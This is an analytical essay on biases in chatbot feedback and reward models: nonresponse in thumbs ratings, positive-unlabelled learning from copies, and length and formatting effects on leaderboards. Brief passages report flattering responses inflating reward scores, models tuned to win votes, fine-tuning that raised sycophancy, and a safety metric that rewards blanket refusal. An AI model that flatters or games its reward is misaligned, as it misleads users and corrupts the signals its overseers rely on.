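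With a 2% response rate, almost every training example for the second output is an unanswered survey. The team therefore trained it on equal numbers of answered and unanswered surveys, which meant keeping about one unanswered survey in 49, and then converted its predictions back to the real scale. A prediction of 50% on the balanced data corresponds to a real response rate of 2%, and a prediction of 67% to one of 3.9%. Without this conversion, the weights for users with these two predictions would be 2 and 1.5 instead of 50 and 26.

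To limit the variance, the team clipped the weights at the values for the 25th and 75th percentiles of the predicted response rate. About half of the surveys therefore get one of these two weights, which makes the correction fairly mild.

In an offline test, weighting reduced the squared error of satisfaction predictions for people with low predicted response rates and didn't increase it for people with high ones. But the test could only use people who had answered, so it doesn't show that predictions improved for people who never answer.

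The team also used the new predictions to rank recommendations for real users. Dissatisfying engagement fell significantly overall. It fell most in the group with the lowest response rates (below 0.84%) and rose slightly in the group with the highest (between 2.6% and 4.8%). This is encouraging, but some of the differences between groups are due to chance, because the team formed the groups by sorting users into buckets at random and ranking the buckets by response rate. The paper also doesn't define its measure of dissatisfying engagement. If the measure depends on voluntary surveys, the new ranking could have changed who answered them.

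Random assignment doesn't prevent the bias that arises when users choose whether to respond. *User Sentiment as a Success Metric* (Yildiz, Safyan and Harper, 2019) simulated an experiment in which a new feature had no effect on satisfaction but raised the survey response rate from 9% to 15%. The average score among respondents still differed by 0.07 between the two groups. Yildiz and colleagues correct each group separately using recorded variables, which works only if those variables explain the link between satisfaction and responding.

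### When satisfaction itself decides who responds

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers and 600 of them satisfy the user. Satisfied users give feedback 10% of the time and dissatisfied users 20% of the time. The company receives 60 thumbs-up and 80 thumbs-down, so observed satisfaction is 43%.

The overall response rate is 14% (140 of 1,000 users), so an analyst who knows nothing else weights every rating by 1/0.14, or about 7.1. The 60 thumbs-up then count as 429 answers and the 80 thumbs-down as 571, so the estimated satisfaction rate is still 43%. The correct weights are 10 for a thumbs-up and 5 for a thumbs-down, but to calculate them the analyst would have to know how many of the silent users were satisfied, which is the quantity being estimated. Ignorability fails here because users' judgements affect whether they respond.

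Recorded features help correct this bias only as far as they predict satisfaction. Suppose half of the answers are about coding and satisfy 80% of users, half are casual chat and satisfy 40%, and dissatisfied users are twice as likely to leave feedback. Coding then gets 40 thumbs-up for every 20 thumbs-down, or 67% positive, and chat gets 20 for every 60, or 25%. Weighting each topic by its share of traffic gives an estimate of 46%, compared with 43% without weighting and a true satisfaction rate of 60%. The weighting therefore recovers only 3 of the 17 missing points.

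What the company can do is calculate how wrong the ratings might be. Let κ be the response rate of dissatisfied users divided by that of satisfied users. With U thumbs-up and D thumbs-down, the true share of satisfied users is

U / (U + D/κ)

Each row of the table describes a different chatbot, and all four would produce exactly 60 thumbs-up and 80 thumbs-down from 1,000 answers.

| κ | True satisfaction | Satisfied users who respond | Dissatisfied users who respond |
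|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 27% | 22% | 11% |
| 1 | 43% | 14% | 14% |
| 2 | 60% | 10% | 20% |
| 4 | 75% | 8% | 32% |

If the company is confident that dissatisfied users respond between half and twice as often as satisfied ones, the true satisfaction rate is between 27% and 60%. With only 140 ratings, sampling error widens that range to about 21% to 68%. More ratings would reduce the sampling error, but the range of 27% to 60% would remain. Without any assumption about κ, the company knows only that 60 users were satisfied and 80 were not, so the satisfaction rate could be anywhere from 6% to 92%.

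Comparing satisfaction between versions of the chatbot is safer than estimating the level of satisfaction with one version. Suppose a new version gets 70 thumbs-up and 70 thumbs-down. If κ is the same for both versions, the new one is better whatever the value of κ, because κ multiplies the odds of satisfaction for both by the same amount. But if κ is a third larger for the old version, the two are equally good. A warmer sign-off in the new version might change κ by that much.

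The same reasoning applies to a reward model that learns to distinguish thumbs-up from thumbs-down and ignores silence. With a logistic loss, it learns

observed log-odds = true log-odds − log κ

If κ is 2 for every response, each score is 0.69 too low, but the differences between scores are correct, and only the differences matter for training. A response-rate bias can therefore make a satisfaction report badly wrong without harming a reward model.

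The harm comes when κ depends on the response. Suppose two responses each satisfy 60% of users. The plain response gets feedback from 10% of satisfied users and 20% of dissatisfied users. The other ends with a compliment, which doubles the feedback rate among satisfied users to 20%. The plain response then gets 43% positive ratings and the flattering one gets 60%, so the reward model scores the flattering response 0.69 higher. Meta's thumbs-up at farewells could have this effect.

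### Adding assumptions about response rates

Morandi and Viswanathan's method starts by sorting conversations into topics. A text encoder turns each prompt into a list of numbers, and a clustering algorithm groups prompts with similar numbers. For each topic c, the analyst counts the conversations n_c, the ratings m_c and the positive ratings y_c. With N conversations in all, the basic estimate is

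Σ (n_c / N) · (y_c / m_c)

This weights each topic by its share of traffic instead of its share of the feedback. A hierarchical Bayesian model also pulls the estimates for topics with few ratings towards the overall average. The basic version assumes that within a topic, satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to give feedback.

The full version drops that assumption and gives each topic separate response rates for satisfied and dissatisfied users. Each topic then has three unknowns, the two rates and the true quality, but the log contains only two useful numbers, the counts of positive and negative ratings. As in the table above, infinitely many combinations fit. Morandi and Viswanathan therefore add prior assumptions that satisfied users respond about 7% of the time (roughly 4% to 11%) and that κ is about 2.5 (roughly 1.4 to 4.6). They add no such information about quality.

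They tested the method on UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which the AI model GPT-4 scored four responses to each prompt. They took 5,000 prompts and counted a response as satisfactory if its score was at least 7 out of 10. The clustering algorithm found 18 topics but couldn't place 49% of the responses, which the team dropped. In the remaining 10,232, the true satisfaction rate was 62.5%. The team then simulated users who rated some responses, with κ drawn separately for each topic between 1 and a chosen maximum. The errors, in percentage points, were:

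| Largest possible κ | Plain average | Topic weights only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 11.8 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 24.6 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 31.2 | 12.9 |

Topic weights give almost perfect estimates when satisfaction doesn't affect who responds, but poor ones when it does. The full method is much better than no correction in the last three rows but worse in the first, because it assumes a bias that isn't there. With a maximum of 10, it estimated 54.8% satisfaction, with a 95% interval of 37.6% to 72.0%. In 50 repetitions the interval always contained the true value, but it was typically 40 percentage points wide, no narrower than the simple bounds in the earlier example.

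The test also favoured the method. The simulated response rates for satisfied users ranged evenly from 2% to 12%, so they averaged 7%, which is where the prior is centred. Satisfied users did not respond more often than dissatisfied ones in any simulated topic, although they did in Google's surveys. If 60% of users are satisfied, and satisfied users respond at 20% and dissatisfied ones at 10%, observed satisfaction is 75%, which is already too high. A correction with κ fixed at 2.5 would raise it to 88%.

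Morandi and Viswanathan propose setting the priors from a company's own dashboard. For example, if thumbs-down outnumber thumbs-up by two to one, the company would centre its prior for κ on 2. This is right only if half of the answers are satisfactory. They argue that the error is small because any commercial chatbot would satisfy between 30% and 70% of users, but the true figure in the deployment they cite was 83%. Only 34% of the ratings there were thumbs-up, so their method would centre the prior on 1.9. If satisfaction alone explained the gap between 34% and 83%, κ would be about 9.5.

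A good fit to the ratings can't validate the priors either. Morandi and Viswanathan compared models by how well they predicted the counts for a topic left out of the fitting. The basic model, which estimated satisfaction at 36%, scored −134.7, and the full model, which estimated it at 55%, scored −133.6. The difference in scores was well within the margin of error. They recommend other checks instead, including one that uses a small set of conversations whose quality people have judged.

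### Asking a random sample

The direct remedy is to choose conversations at random, ask those users whether the answer satisfied them, and follow up with those who don't reply. When drawing the sample, the software should ignore whether a user has already pressed a feedback button. It should also record each conversation's chance of selection and take at most one conversation per user, since several answers from one person provide less information than the same number from different people.

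If everyone replies, the 95% margin of error for n answers is at most

1.96 · √(0.25 / n)

About 1,000 completed answers give a margin of error of 3 percentage points, however many conversations the chatbot has. Reducing the margin to 1 point would take about 9,600 answers. A breakdown by topic needs more than 1,000 answers, because spreading that many evenly over ten topics leaves a margin of about 10 points for each topic.

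But random invitations are not enough. Google's surveys went to users uniformly, and 98% went unanswered. At that rate a company would have to send 50,000 invitations to get 1,000 answers, and the 3-point margin would ignore the possible bias from the 49,000 people who stayed silent. The size of that bias is

share who don't answer · (average of those who answer − average of those who don't)

Suppose a company asks 2,000 users for feedback, of whom 1,200 are satisfied, and 1,000 reply. If 540 of the replies are positive, the estimated satisfaction rate is 54%. The 1,000 users who didn't reply include the other 660 satisfied users, or 66%, so the error is 0.5 · (54 − 66) = −6 points. This is about twice the usual 95% margin of error for 1,000 replies, which is 3 points, and inviting more people wouldn't reduce it.

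At the extremes, either everyone who didn't answer was satisfied or nobody was. With half of the sample missing, the true satisfaction rate could therefore be anywhere from 27% to 77%. The width of this range equals the share of people who don't answer, so a team that wants it no wider than 6 points needs answers from at least 94% of its sample.

Pursuing every silent user is expensive, but the company can pursue a random few. The statisticians Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz proposed this for postal surveys in 1946. In the example, the company would pick 200 of the 1,000 silent users at random and offer them reminders, a phone call or payment until nearly all had answered. If 132 of them were satisfied, each would stand for five silent users, and the estimate would be

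(540 + 5 · 132) / 2,000 = 60%

This is IPS with a propensity of 20% that the company set, so it doesn't have to be estimated from features. The margin is about 3.6 points, slightly wider than for 1,000 complete answers, but the bias is gone if nearly all of the 200 reply. If half of them also refuse, part of the bias returns. Paying users and asking them repeatedly may also change what they report, so the company should ask soon after the user reads the answer and show the answer again.

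A sample this small can't train a reward model, but it can calibrate a much larger log of thumbs. If the sample puts satisfaction at 60% and the log has four thumbs-down for every three thumbs-up, then

κ = (4/3) · (0.6/0.4) = 2

With a 3-point margin on the 60%, κ lies between about 1.8 and 2.3, a much narrower range than the 0.5 to 2 that the company had to assume before. Applying this κ to individual topics or responses assumes that it is the same for all of them, which Meta's experience makes doubtful. For a reward model, the most useful additional answers would so be about the kinds of response most likely to change who presses the button, such as clarifying questions and farewells. The company should repeat the sample after each major release, because a new model can change who responds even if the buttons stay the same, although Morandi and Viswanathan expect response habits to hold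 until the buttons change.

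## Reward models trained on clicks, copies and upvotes

When someone asks a chatbot for a spreadsheet formula and copies the answer, the software can record the copy without asking for a rating. Researchers call behaviour like this implicit feedback when they infer satisfaction from it. It takes almost no effort to collect, but it is one-sided, because a user who didn't copy the formula may have found it useless or typed it in by hand.

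A log of copies therefore contains known successes and unlabelled cases, but no known failures. Learning from such data is called positive-unlabelled learning. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption*, give the example of medical records, which list the diseases doctors have diagnosed. Many people with diabetes are undiagnosed, so a record that doesn't mention diabetes doesn't show that the patient doesn't have it.

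Two methods from 2026, ImplicitRM and CausalRM, apply ideas from recommender systems to reward models trained on this kind of feedback.

### Satisfaction multiplied by action

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, introduce ImplicitRM. They treat each copy as the product of two yes-or-no variables:

copied = satisfied × active

A user is "active" if they would copy the response on this occasion provided they liked it. People who want a formula are often active, while people who want comfort after a bad day rarely are, however good the reply. In this section, the propensity is the probability that a user is active. The two variables divide responses into four groups:

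| Satisfied | Active | What the log records |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Copy |
| Yes | No | Nothing |
| No | Yes | Nothing |
| No | No | Nothing |

ImplicitRM trains two models together. The reward model reads the prompt and response and estimates the probability s that the user is satisfied. The propensity model reads the same text and estimates the probability t that the user is active. If satisfaction and action are independent given the text, the probability of a copy is st, and Bayes' rule gives the probabilities for a response that nobody copied:

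P(satisfied | not copied) = s(1 − t) / (1 − st)

P(active | not copied) = t(1 − s) / (1 − st)

Suppose s is 60% and t is 20%, so users copy the response 12% of the time. When they don't copy it, the chance is 55% that they were satisfied but inactive, 9% that they were active but dissatisfied, and 36% that they were neither satisfied nor active.

Each round of training computes these probabilities from the current models, then holds them fixed while both models update. The reward model treats a copied response as a full success and an uncopied one as 55% success and 45% failure. The propensity model treats the copied response as fully active and the uncopied one as 9% active. The next round recomputes the probabilities from the new values of s and t. Bekker and Davis used a very similar alternating procedure in 2018.

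Wang, Yang and colleagues prove that the reward model's loss is unbiased if the group probabilities are correct. In the example, 12% of cases count as full successes and the other 88% as 0.55 of a success each, which averages to 60%, the true satisfaction rate. But the method calculates the group probabilities from s and t, so they are generally correct only when the reward model is already correct. The theorem therefore shows that training would stay at the right answer if it got there, but not that it will get there.

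Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, warned about losses of this kind. A model that predicts satisfaction for every response gets a perfect loss of zero, because the loss then counts every unlabelled case as a success too. They recommend a loss that uses only the propensity. If the propensity is 20%, each copy counts as 5 successes and −4 failures, and each uncopied response counts as one failure. With 12 copies among 100 responses, this gives the correct totals of 60 successes and 88 − 48 = 40 failures. This loss is unbiased whatever the reward model predicts, provided the propensity is right.

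### Copies reveal only the product

Without further assumptions, a log of copies can't determine the satisfaction rate or the propensity, which is the probability that a satisfied user copies the response. If 60% of users are satisfied and the propensity is 20%, users copy the response 12% of the time. They also copy it 12% of the time if 30% are satisfied and the propensity is 40%. Both pairs of values give every possible log the same probability, so no amount of data can distinguish them. With a copy rate of 12%, the true satisfaction rate could be anything from 12%, if every satisfied user copies the response, to 100%, if only 12% of them do.

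Alternating between the two models doesn't solve this problem. To see why, treat s and t as free numbers for a single text that users copy with probability c, and let each round fit its targets exactly. One round multiplies 1 − s by (1 − c)/(1 − st), and it multiplies 1 − t by the same factor. The ratio of 1 − s to 1 − t therefore never changes, and the starting values decide where training ends. For a response with a copy rate of 12%:

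| Starting satisfaction and propensity | Final satisfaction | Final propensity | Predicted copy rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 50% | 67% | 18% | 12% |
| 50% and 50% | 35% | 35% | 12% |
| 50% and 80% | 18% | 67% | 12% |

All three solutions fit the data perfectly, and swapping the two models turns the first solution into the last. The swap doesn't change the predicted copy rates, so we can't tell from the log which model measures satisfaction. ImplicitRM's design doesn't distinguish them either, since both are small networks with the same layers and input.

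If both models start at 50% for every text, each ends at the square root of that text's copy rate. A reward model trained this way would therefore rank responses by copy rate. A comforting reply that people like but never copy would still score below a mediocre formula, the error ImplicitRM is meant to correct.

Real networks share parameters across texts, so they can't choose s and t separately for each one. This rules out some solutions, but a flexible network can still fit many others. For instance, Bekker and Davis point out that setting every propensity to 1 and predicting the recorded labels fits the data perfectly. They steer training away from this solution by slightly lowering the estimated propensities in each round.

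### Results on three datasets

Wang, Yang and colleagues tested ImplicitRM on HelpSteer (an earlier NVIDIA dataset of rated responses), UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF, which includes ratings of how harmful responses are. They used R² to measure how well each reward model predicted the true labels of test responses. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always predicts the average. The uncorrected model treats every uncopied response as a failure.

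| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.118 | 0.146 | 0.554 |
| Inverse propensity scoring (IPS) | 0.055 | 0.148 | 0.591 |
| Doubly robust | 0.103 | 0.231 | 0.501 |
| StableDR | 0.179 | 0.365 | 0.695 |
| Best competing method | 0.279 | 0.475 | 0.754 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.311 | 0.521 | 0.787 |

On HelpSteer, plain IPS and the ordinary doubly robust estimator, which adds predicted outcomes to the weights, both did worse than no correction. Both methods need some recorded failures, but dissatisfied users never copy a response, so failures cannot be recorded and positivity is violated. Wang, Yang and colleagues adapted the methods by counting uncopied responses as failures, which brings back the error the weights were supposed to remove.

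The IPS results on the other two datasets are less reliable. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the prediction error reported for IPS implies an R² of about 0.70, but the reported R² is 0.59. UltraFeedback has a smaller mismatch.

The best competing method differed across the three datasets, but all three methods came from research on positive-unlabelled data or noisy labels. ImplicitRM beat them by 0.03 to 0.05. It also beat the uncorrected model when both were built on other language models. With Qwen3-8B, for example, R² on PKU-SafeRLHF rose from 0.479 to 0.755.

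Removing the group of satisfied but inactive users from the method lowered R² to 0.244 on HelpSteer, 0.446 on UltraFeedback and 0.685 on PKU-SafeRLHF. In a separate experiment, freezing the propensity model lowered it to 0.219, 0.395 and 0.646, respectively.

The first of these experiments removes the satisfied but inactive group, so every uncopied response counts as a complete failure and the reward model's loss is identical to the uncorrected model's. The propensity model can't affect the reward model either, because the two networks share only a frozen language model. Yet R² was 0.244 on HelpSteer, compared with 0.118 for the uncorrected model, and 0.446 on UltraFeedback, compared with 0.146. If the description of the experiment is accurate, something other than the loss caused these gaps, perhaps the tuning or the point at which training stopped. The gaps are several times larger than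 ImplicitRM's lead over the best competing method.

R² is also an awkward measure for a reward model, because it penalises predictions that are too low overall even if they rank responses perfectly. Suppose half of responses satisfy users, the model identifies them perfectly, and satisfied users copy 10% of the time. The uncorrected model predicts 10% for the good responses and zero for the bad ones, which gives an R² of −0.62. Replacing each prediction with its square root raises R² to 0.06 without changing the ranking.

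That gain of 0.68 is close to the one Wang, Yang and colleagues report. On UltraFeedback, ImplicitRM led the uncorrected model by about 0.65 when the log recorded 10% of the satisfied cases as copies, and by about 0.10 when it recorded 90%. ImplicitRM may therefore have only rescaled its predictions. The similarity doesn't prove this, but the paper gives no measure of ranking, such as AUC, that would rule it out.

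The team also used the reward models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF to train two language models, and an AI judge then scored how safely these answered harmful requests. The scores for Qwen2.5-7B were:

| Reward model | HarmBench | StrongReject | WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.838 | 0.901 | 0.765 |
| SelectMix | 0.903 | 0.944 | 0.841 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.926 | 0.971 | 0.883 |

SelectMix, a method for noisy labels, was the strongest competitor on UltraFeedback. Rescaling is less likely to explain the gains, because the training algorithm, GRPO, standardises the rewards among answers to the same prompt. The gains could still come from the unexplained differences in how the reward models were trained. The judge counted any refusal as safe, so a language model that refused every request would have scored 1.0. The experiment didn't measure whether the models stayed helpful.

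### What the simulated users did

None of these datasets contains real copies or clicks. Wang, Yang and colleagues, several of whom work for the social media company Xiaohongshu, generated the feedback from existing ratings. They split the ratings at the median and treated the upper part as satisfied. According to the paper's appendix, they then set the probability of being active to

0.5^(1 − satisfied)

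where "satisfied" is 1 or 0. A satisfied user is therefore always active, and a dissatisfied user is active half of the time. The second figure has no effect on the log, because dissatisfied users never copy anything. Finally, the team hid or restored copies at random until the log contained a chosen share of the satisfied cases.

This procedure gives every satisfied user the same chance of copying the response, whether it is a formula or a message of sympathy. Researchers call this assumption "selected completely at random". Wang, Yang and colleagues themselves argue that it fails for real feedback, and they designed their method for cases where it fails. If "satisfied" in the procedure's formula meant the original rating instead of 1 or 0, more satisfied users would copy more often, but the type of text would still have no separate effect.

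When the propensity is the same everywhere, the correction is simple:

P(satisfied) = P(copied) / propensity

Dividing every prediction by the same number doesn't change the ranking, so the uncorrected model would rank responses correctly with enough data. The experiments therefore test whether a method can handle missing negative labels, but not whether it can handle copying habits that vary between types of response.

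Wang, Yang and colleagues take the result with the frozen propensity model as evidence that propensities vary between responses, but in their simulation all satisfied users had the same propensity. Freezing the model probably hurt performance because it fixed the propensity at the wrong value.

In a more demanding simulation, satisfied users would copy code 50% of the time and sympathetic messages 5% of the time. The reward model would pass if it still gave code and sympathetic messages the same score when they satisfied users equally.

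### Separating satisfaction from action

One way to separate users' satisfaction from their tendency to act on it is to find a feature that affects only the tendency to act. Suppose that copying habits depend only on the user's device, and satisfaction depends only on the response. Users copy response A 12% of the time on computers and 3% on phones, and response B 16% of the time on computers and 4% on phones. On either device, B satisfies a third more users than A, and users are four times as likely to copy a given response on a computer as on a phone.

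As with examination rates in web search, this ranks A and B correctly but doesn't give the share of users each satisfies, which could be 60% and 80%, or 30% and 40%.

Bekker, Robberechts and Davis generalise this idea by letting the propensity depend on only some of the features that predict satisfaction. If it depends only on the topic, for example, an analyst can compare responses within a topic by their copy rates. To compare responses across topics, the analyst needs another assumption, such as that each topic has a recognisable kind of response that satisfies everyone. If the most-copied kind of coding answer has a copy rate of 20%, the propensity for coding is then 20%, and an answer copied 12% of the time satisfies 60% of users. But if the most-copied kind satisfies only 80% of users, the propensity is 25% and the other answer satisfies 48%.

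Another approach restricts the mathematical form of both models. In *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data*, Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues (2022) prove that if satisfaction and propensity are both logistic functions of a weighted sum of the features, unlimited data determine the two functions, but not which is which. To tell them apart, they assume the satisfaction function has the larger coefficients.

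This works because a logistic curve has a fixed shape. Suppose the copy rate rises with answer length and levels off at 20%. If the propensity is constant and satisfaction follows a logistic curve in length, satisfaction must approach 100% for long answers, so the propensity is 20%. But if satisfaction actually levels off at 60%, the propensity is 33%. Nobody can tell from the data alone whether the logistic assumption is right.

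A random audit, which asks a random sample of users whether the answer satisfied them, requires fewer assumptions. If users copied 12% of coding answers and 60% of the audited users were satisfied, the copying propensity for coding answers is 20%. With 400 audit responses, sampling error would put it between about 18% and 22%. Repeating the audit for each major type of conversation would show where copying habits differ.

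ImplicitRM uses none of these remedies. Its two models take the same text as input, neither has a restricted form, and its training procedure doesn't include an audit.

### CausalRM and labels that may be wrong

ImplicitRM assumes that every copy indicates satisfaction. But people sometimes click by mistake, or copy a bad answer to show a colleague its flaws. *CausalRM*, by Wang, Pan and colleagues, addresses both these labeling errors and selective feedback. Its corrected loss models how wrong labels arise and is designed to match the loss on error-free labels. The method also weights each example using the propensity, here the probability that a user gives feedback on a given response.

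The CausalRM abstract reports gains of 49.2% on WildGuardMix and 32.7% on HarmBench, but doesn't name the baseline. If these are relative gains in a safety score with a maximum of 1, the baseline on WildGuardMix was at most 0.67. The uncorrected model in the ImplicitRM experiments scored 0.765, so it could not have improved by more than 31%. CausalRM's larger percentage gain therefore doesn't show that it is a better method than ImplicitRM.

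The abstract mentions no outside source, such as an audit, for the error rates or propensities. It also states that users tend to give feedback on responses they feel strongly about. Weighting can correct for this only if the text predicts those feelings. Otherwise ignorability fails, as it does for thumbs ratings.

*CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with both papers, acknowledges that error rates which vary from case to case are "generally unidentifiable from noisy feedback alone". To solve this, it adds a small set of labels known to be correct.

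Let μ be the probability that a satisfied user's label is recorded as negative, and ν the probability that a dissatisfied user's label is recorded as positive. The corrected loss for a recorded positive is

[(1 − ν) · loss(positive) − μ · loss(negative)] / (1 − μ − ν)

and for a recorded negative it is

[(1 − μ) · loss(negative) − ν · loss(positive)] / (1 − μ − ν)

If μ and ν are equal, this reduces to the standard correction for labels with a single error rate. The general form also covers copies, because a satisfied user who doesn't copy is a positive case recorded as negative. With a propensity of 20%, μ is 0.8 and ν is 0, so each copy counts as 5 successes and −4 failures, the same weights as in the loss of Bekker, Robberechts and Davis.

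CleanRM estimates μ and ν for each response with a separate network. It uses them to convert the noisy labels into estimates of true satisfaction, then matches the responses to similar ones in the clean set. The network learns to make the matched labels agree through optimal transport, which finds the way to turn one distribution into another with the least total movement. A reward model then trains on all the noisy labels with the corrected loss.

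The experiments used the same three datasets as ImplicitRM, again with simulated errors, but the error rates varied with the text. Pan and colleagues kept 5% of the training labels clean. R² on PKU-SafeRLHF was 0.652 without correction, 0.771 for the best competing method and 0.803 for CleanRM. On HelpSteer, the figures were −0.187, 0.291 and 0.343. When the team replaced the individual error rates with a single rate for all responses, R² on HelpSteer fell to 0.100.

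This is better evidence that a method can handle errors that vary between responses. However, the comparison doesn't include a reward model trained only on the clean labels. In all these experiments, training adjusted only small networks on top of a frozen language model, which in the main tests was already a reward model. A few thousand clean labels might have been enough to train such a network fairly well.

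Copies would also be a much harder case than those Pan and colleagues tested on UltraFeedback, where they varied the error rates from 5% to 20%. If only 2% of satisfied users copy a response, the error rate μ is 98%, and each copy counts as 50 successes and −49 failures. A few extra copies would then change the estimate a lot, even if the propensity were known exactly.

Pan and colleagues suggest getting the clean labels from expert audits or repeated annotation, but experts' labels would calibrate the reward model to the experts' preferences instead of the users'.

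### Feedback from real users

*What to Edit Next* (2026) describes a reward model trained on real clicks. An image-editing assistant displays three suggestions for the next edit, picked at random from a longer list. If a user clicks the third, the researchers record that it beat the first and the second. They ignore any suggestions below the click, because the user may not have seen them. They fitted an ordinary Bradley-Terry model to the resulting 173,071 pairs.

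Comparing suggestions within one display avoids having to guess why some users clicked nothing, because a user who clicked was clearly active and had probably seen the suggestions above the one they clicked. The researchers acknowledge that this reduces the effect of display position but does not remove it.

The rule also depends on how the software orders the suggestions. A click on the first suggestion produces no pairs, so the winner of every pair appeared below the loser. If the order is random, every suggestion is equally likely to appear in each position. But if the software always put the best suggestion first, that suggestion could never win a pair, and the reward model would learn to score it too low.

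*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* records both behaviour and stated preferences for the same responses, so one can be checked against the other. Reward models that used only the text correctly predicted which of two responses people preferred in about 55% of comparisons, and adding mouse and gaze records raised this to 64%. The true improvement may be smaller, because the researchers chose the 50 most useful features using all 695 comparisons, including those they later used for testing.

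Even the 64% figure shows how much noisier real behaviour can be than the simulated copies, which always meant the user was satisfied. A chatbot company could check copying in a similar way with a random audit, measuring how often a copy means the user was satisfied and how often satisfied users copy code compared with messages of sympathy.

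## Length, formatting and differences between users

People choosing between two answers tend to pick the one that is longer and has more headings, lists and bold text. Whether this is an error is harder to tell than with an answer's position on the screen, because length and formatting are part of the answer itself. For example, people may prefer a long answer because it is thorough or only because it looks thorough.

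### Longer and slower answers on SEAL Showdown

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* (2025) describes a leaderboard built into a chat application, where people talk to a model of their choice. Occasionally, the application prompts a user to compare two responses. Users can decline, but only before they see the responses, so the quality of a pair can't affect who takes part. One response comes from the model already in use and the other from another model that the application picks. Both load at the same time, without model names. The user chooses left, right, "both good" or "both bad", and the conversation continues from the winner.

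A response 2,000 tokens shorter than the one it was compared with won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Ties probably account for the remaining 13%. Excluding them, the longer response won about 77% of the time, which an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit would turn into a reward gap of 1.2. These are raw win rates, so part of the gap may arise because better models write longer responses.

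To separate the two, Scale AI adds several terms to the score gap between the models:

b + c · current + γ₁ · Δlength + γ₂ · Δformatting + γ₃ · Δloading time

Here b is the order intercept, and c is any advantage of the model already in use. Each Δ is the left response's value minus the right one's. Formatting is the number of Markdown elements, such as headings and list items. The leaderboard then ranks the models by their scores alone.

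Longer, more heavily formatted and slower responses won more often. Scale AI guesses that people take a wait as a sign of careful thought, but acknowledges that unmeasured factors could explain the associations. For example, a model that reasons before it answers is slower and may also give better answers. Controlling for loading time would then remove some of the benefit of reasoning.

A model's rank is one plus the number of models that clearly outscore it, so several can share a rank. The controls changed the ranks as follows:

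| Model | No control | Loading time | Length | Formatting | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Thinking) | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

The Gemini models wrote the longest answers and lost the most from the length control. OpenAI's o3 gained four places from the formatting control because it often returned plain text through the interface that Scale AI used. Instructing it to use Markdown might have had a similar effect.

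### Style control on Arena

Scale AI's method builds on one that LMSYS's *Does style matter?* introduced for Chatbot Arena in August 2024. It controls for length and for the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. It measures each feature as a relative difference between the two responses, (A − B) / (A + B). A gap of 20 tokens therefore counts as 0.02 between responses of 520 and 500 tokens, but as 0.33 between responses of 40 and 20 tokens.

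Length had by far the largest coefficient, 0.249 per standard deviation, while the others were between 0.019 and 0.031. If two equally strong models gave answers with the same formatting, an answer one standard deviation longer than the other would win 56% of the time. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, because long answers contain more lists. With all four controls, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th place and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

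Style control has been the default view of Arena's leaderboard since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026). *RSI Arena* applies the same method to its own votes. Its length coefficients were 0.169 and 0.394 in two stages of voting, both with intervals wide enough to include Arena's coefficient of 0.249. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) extended the method to emotional tone as newer models were becoming more expressive.

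Companies have a reason to tune their models for such features. Willison (2025) quotes an Arena statement, also from that April, that the Llama 4 model Meta had entered was customised "to optimize for human preference".

### When the influence is a bias

For example, suppose models X and Y answer questions about stains. X's answers are on average 200 tokens longer, and X wins 60% of the comparisons, a gap of 0.4 in log-odds. Each model's answers also vary enough in length to estimate that every extra 100 tokens adds 0.2 to the gap. Style control therefore attributes X's whole lead to length and scores the models equally.

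Perhaps X's extra tokens only restate the question and wish the user luck, so both models give the same advice and raters mistake length for thoroughness. In that case, the adjusted gap of zero is correct.

But perhaps every extra 100 tokens contains another useful step, such as testing the iron on a hidden corner first, and people prefer X because its advice works better. The votes and lengths are the same as before, so the adjusted gap is again zero, but this time the adjustment has removed a real advantage of 0.4. If padding accounted for 0.05 of the effect per 100 tokens and content for 0.15, the correct gap would be 0.3. A regression on votes and lengths can't distinguish these cases. LMSYS acknowledges this problem, giving the example that a worked explanation makes an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better.

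The problem is worse for a reward model than for a leaderboard, which gives each model one fixed score that can't vary with the length of a particular answer. A reward model scores each answer from its text, so its score can depend on length. If an engineer adds a separate length term to the loss, any part of the length effect can move from that term into the reward without changing the predictions. An order intercept avoids this because a model that scores one response at a time has no information about order. For length, the engineer needs a further constraint. ODIN, for example, trains the reward to be uncorrelated with length, but this can penalise useful detail along with padding.

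Scale AI adjusts for style because it wants to measure models' capabilities. The case against adjusting is that people may have good reasons to like formatting, since headings help a reader find the right step. A ranking that subtracts something people value no longer measures their preferences. Style is also hard to separate from substance. *MedArena* (2026), in which clinicians compare medical answers, counts citations as style, even though a citation lets a clinician check a claim.

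Whether to correct for a feature such as bold text depends on the target of correction, meaning who judges and under what conditions. If the log favours answers with more bold text, that advantage is a bias if it would disappear when people read both answers in full, and part of their preference if it would remain. Loading time is a simpler case because it isn't part of the text the reward model scores.

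Training a model on real preferences can still cause problems. In *PRISM-X* (2026), fine-tuning on individual users' preferences made answers more sycophantic and about 297 characters longer than the 879-character baseline.

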